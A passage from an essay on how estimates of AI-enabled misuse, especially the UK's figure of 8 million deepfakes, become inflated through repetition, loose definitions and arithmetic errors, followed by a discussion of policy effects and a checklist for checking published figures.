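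By early 2025 the UK government was using the number. Its *Innovating to detect deepfakes and protect the public* gave "a projected eight million" for 2025, without a source, and Biometric Update's *UK government declares deepfakes ‘greatest challenge of the online age’* repeated the figure. A year later the government presented the projection first as an estimate and then as a fact, apparently without anyone having done a count. On 5 February 2026 its *Government leads global fight against deepfake threats* put the number "estimated to have been shared" at 8,000,000. Two weeks later its *Science-led collaboration against deepfakes* stated that around eight million "were shared".

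Other publications credited the number to different sources. Colman's *1,500% Surge in Deepfakes*, written for a company that sells deepfake detection, cited a government "study". Cyprus Mail's *Britain to work with Microsoft to build deepfake detection system* (2026) cited "government figures". Lyu's *2026 will be the year you get fooled by a deepfake* (2025) credited DeepStrike, a cybersecurity firm that had only repeated the government's number. DeepStrike's own page, Khalil's *Deepfake Statistics 2026* (2025), now explains the mistake. A reader who saw the number in all these places could easily think that a government, a security firm and a university researcher had each confirmed it.

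The growth rate changed as well. Lyu, a computer scientist who studies deepfakes, gave annual growth "nearing 900%", and Miyachi (2026), in *Deepfakes Year in Review*, gave nearly 1,500%. A rise from 500,000 to 8 million is sixteenfold, or 1,500%, over two years. The annual rate is the square root of 16, which means that the number quadruples each year, a growth of 300%. The other two rates would lead to very different totals:

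| Annual growth | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300% | 500,000 | 2 million | 8 million |
| 900% | 500,000 | 5 million | 50 million |
| 1,500% | 500,000 | 8 million | 128 million |

The 8 million figure may still be far too low. DeepMedia's forecast covered video and voice, while the government's definition also includes images, which are much easier to make. Khalil cites a dataset, built from news reports, that linked 3.46 million synthetic files to just 821 attacks in the first half of 2026, with one tool producing much of the output. Colman also found the 8 million small compared with what his company had observed. When a figure has no source, nobody can tell whether it is too high or too low.

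### How figures become inflated

In the ransomware and deepfake cases, people dropped qualifications as they repeated a number. "Projected" became "estimated" and then disappeared, and a claim about gangs that use AI became a claim about attacks powered by AI. People also drop "up to" from upper bounds, as happened with the OECD's 27% figure for fake Chinese shoes.

Broad definitions usually inflate a figure before anyone repeats it. A rule that counts whole gangs or any mention of AI is easy to apply because nobody has to examine the cases. The tip line's total for AI-related reports grew large for this reason.

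Steps that each look harmless can together greatly inflate an estimate, even if nobody invents anything. Suppose AI made 4% of a country's frauds possible. Counting every fraud in which offenders used AI might give 8%, with a margin of error that reaches 16%. A journalist quotes the 16% without "up to", and a consultant then projects that the share will double by next year. The published figure is 32%, eight times the share that AI made possible.

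Figures can be too high even when every analyst is honest and careful. Suppose the true share is 20%, and ten security firms each estimate it with a typical error of five percentage points in either direction. On average, the highest of the ten estimates will be about 28%. If newspapers quote the most striking number, readers will see 28% instead of the average of 20%. Commercial interests make this worse, because a firm that sells protection is more likely to publicize a high result than a low one.

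### Effects on policy

An inflated estimate of the share of attacks driven by AI can lead organisations to spend money on the wrong defence. Suppose a company can spend £500,000 on a tool that stops a fifth of AI-driven ransomware, or £1 million on faster software updates that stop a fifth of all ransomware. If AI drives 80% of attacks, the tool prevents 16% of them, which is more per pound than the updates prevent. If AI drives 5%, the tool prevents only 1%, and the updates prevent ten times as many attacks per pound. Beaumont made a similar point about the withdrawn paper, writing that the firms that respond to attacks still trace most of them to stolen passwords and unpatched equipment.

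A single large total can also lead legislators to treat different harms alike. Public Knowledge complained that Congress had used the health and safety dangers of some fakes to justify higher penalties for every kind of infringement. Fake heart pills can kill, while a fake handbag mostly costs its brand some sales. A total that adds them together does not show which deserves more attention. A law on AI-enabled misuse would have the same weakness if its sponsors relied on a total that mixed harmless jokes, fraud and sexual images.

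Agencies respond to the numbers used to judge them. GAO found that, among the 25 largest American ports, the top three seized fakes worth over 100 times as much per dollar of relevant imports as the bottom five. It attributed much of the gap to how much priority ports gave the work and how skilled their staff were. Rewarding ports for the value of their seizures might improve the weaker ones, but it would also favour fakes of expensive goods. In 2009 customs valued one shipment of fake sunglasses at $12,146 by domestic value and $7.9 million by suggested retail price. If officers were judged by retail price, finding that shipment would count for more than finding several thousand dangerous pills. An AI company judged by the number of accounts it bans could similarly improve its score by banning more people for trivial reasons.

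A false baseline makes it impossible to judge whether measures such as Britain's ban on creating sexual deepfakes, or its planned ban on "nudifying" tools, are working. If the estimated 8 million deepfakes of 2025 quadrupled in a year, there would be 32 million in 2026. If a proper count then found 20 million, ministers could say their laws had prevented 12 million, and critics could say deepfakes had more than doubled. Neither claim would have any basis, because nobody counted the deepfakes of 2025.

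The government cited the figure when it announced a framework for testing deepfake detectors. That framework is worth having whether the true number is 2 million or 200 million. Such figures cause harm later, when someone uses them to decide how large a programme should be or whether it worked.

Discredited figures also reduce trust in sound ones. Some critics of the ransomware paper thought it had undermined confidence in cybersecurity research generally. A company director who remembers the withdrawn 80% figure may be slower to believe a careful finding of 15%, and may dismiss a real change in how attackers work.

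### The case against waiting for base rates

People who quote high figures have a serious argument, because hidden crime is usually more common than records suggest. The National Police Chiefs' Council's *Police warn of rising threat from sexual deepfakes* cites data from Britain's Revenge Porn Helpline, which supports victims of intimate image abuse. Only 4% of the people who reported abuse to the helpline had also reported it to the police, and the data leave out everyone who contacted neither. A policymaker who counted only confirmed cases would underestimate abuse in this group by a factor of at least 25, a larger error than many of the exaggerations above.

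AI-enabled misuse can also grow faster than researchers can study it. If an offence doubles every six months, an estimate based on data that are 18 months old is one-eighth of the true figure when it is published. When Beaumont criticised the ransomware paper, he also said that "Generative AI ransomware is not a thing". Less than a year later, Sysdig reported JadePuffer, the attack by an AI agent. SoftwareSeni's *AI-Powered Cybersecurity and the Offence-Defence Arms Race* describes how the agent failed to log in, diagnosed the fault and had a working alternative in 31 seconds. Beaumont was right about the 80%, but anyone who took his remark as a forecast would have been unprepared.

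Some organisations have reasons to prefer low numbers. OECD officials told GAO that some companies had hesitated to take part in the study of counterfeits because they did not want the scale of the problem in their industries widely known. Such publicity might make customers stop trusting the product. An AI company has the same reason to prefer a low rate of misuse, and it controls the logs that could prove the rate wrong. Outsiders who respond with a high guess might argue that they are only balancing a number that the company has kept low or never published.

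Overestimating misuse may do less harm than underestimating it. A government that overreacts to voice cloning wastes some money, but if it reacts too late, thousands of people lose their savings.

These are good reasons to act before the evidence is complete, but they don't justify inventing a number. Underreporting is a reason to give a wide range with a high upper limit, which can be calculated as in the example of the helpline's 4%. If offences are growing quickly, an estimate should include its date and a measured growth rate. A high guess doesn't make up for a provider's silence, because readers can't tell how misleading either one is. They would learn more if a regulator required the provider to let an auditor sample its logs.

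Policymakers should not wait for prevalence data before acting on the worst harms. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that someone will use AI to cause £10 billion of damage. The expected loss is £10 million a year, yet there is a 99% chance that ten years will pass without a single case. A policymaker who relied on counts would see no reason to act until the damage was done. Capability tests, which measure what a model can help someone do, give earlier evidence. If a model can guide a beginner through an attack that previously required an expert, its maker has reason to add safeguards even if nobody has yet attempted the attack.

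Relying on capability tests alone would make every capable model look equally dangerous, however few people wanted to misuse it, and almost any restriction could seem justified. Tests work best for harms so severe that even a few cases would be unacceptable. For common offences such as phishing, the number of offenders matters much more, and tests don't measure it.

Many decisions need only a rough idea of prevalence. Suppose a bank is considering phoning customers back on a known number before it releases large transfers. The scheme would cost £2 million a year and stop half of all voice-cloning frauds, which cost £50,000 each on average. Each fraud attempted against the bank's customers therefore represents a saving of £25,000, and the scheme pays for itself at 80 attempts a year:

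*break-even number = yearly cost ÷ (share stopped × average loss)*

If the bank thinks there are between 200 and 3,000 frauds a year, it can go ahead without a better estimate. If it thinks there are between 20 and 3,000, it may be worth paying for a study first, or trying the scheme in one region. The true break-even number is lower, because the calls would also stop fraudsters who imitate a voice without AI. Measures that also work against offenders who don't use AI are a good choice when nobody knows how much of an offence involves AI, because their value depends less on that share.

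### Questions to ask of a published figure

Readers can often check a figure in a few minutes, without any special knowledge of AI or crime.

| Question | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Who published the figure first, and how did they get it? | The trail ends at a press release or leads back to a page you have already seen |
| Was it a count when it first appeared? | Earlier versions include "projected", "up to" or "will be" |
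| What did someone have to find before a case counted? | The rule depends on the offender's reputation, or on any mention of AI |
| What is the total, and who is missing from it? | The total contains only people already under suspicion |
| Does the arithmetic work? | Growth over several years appears as annual growth |
| Do the sources that agree have separate data? | They cite one another |
| Who would be embarrassed if the true figure were much higher or lower? | The only people who could check it are also the ones with something to lose |
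| What would we do differently if it were ten times smaller? | Nobody has asked |

How closely an estimate needs checking depends on whether the policy it supports would still make sense if the true figure were a tenth as large. A framework for testing deepfake detectors probably would, so its supporters can argue for it without citing the estimate. If a policy would not be worth its cost at the lower figure, its supporters should be able to show where the estimate came from before anyone spends the money.
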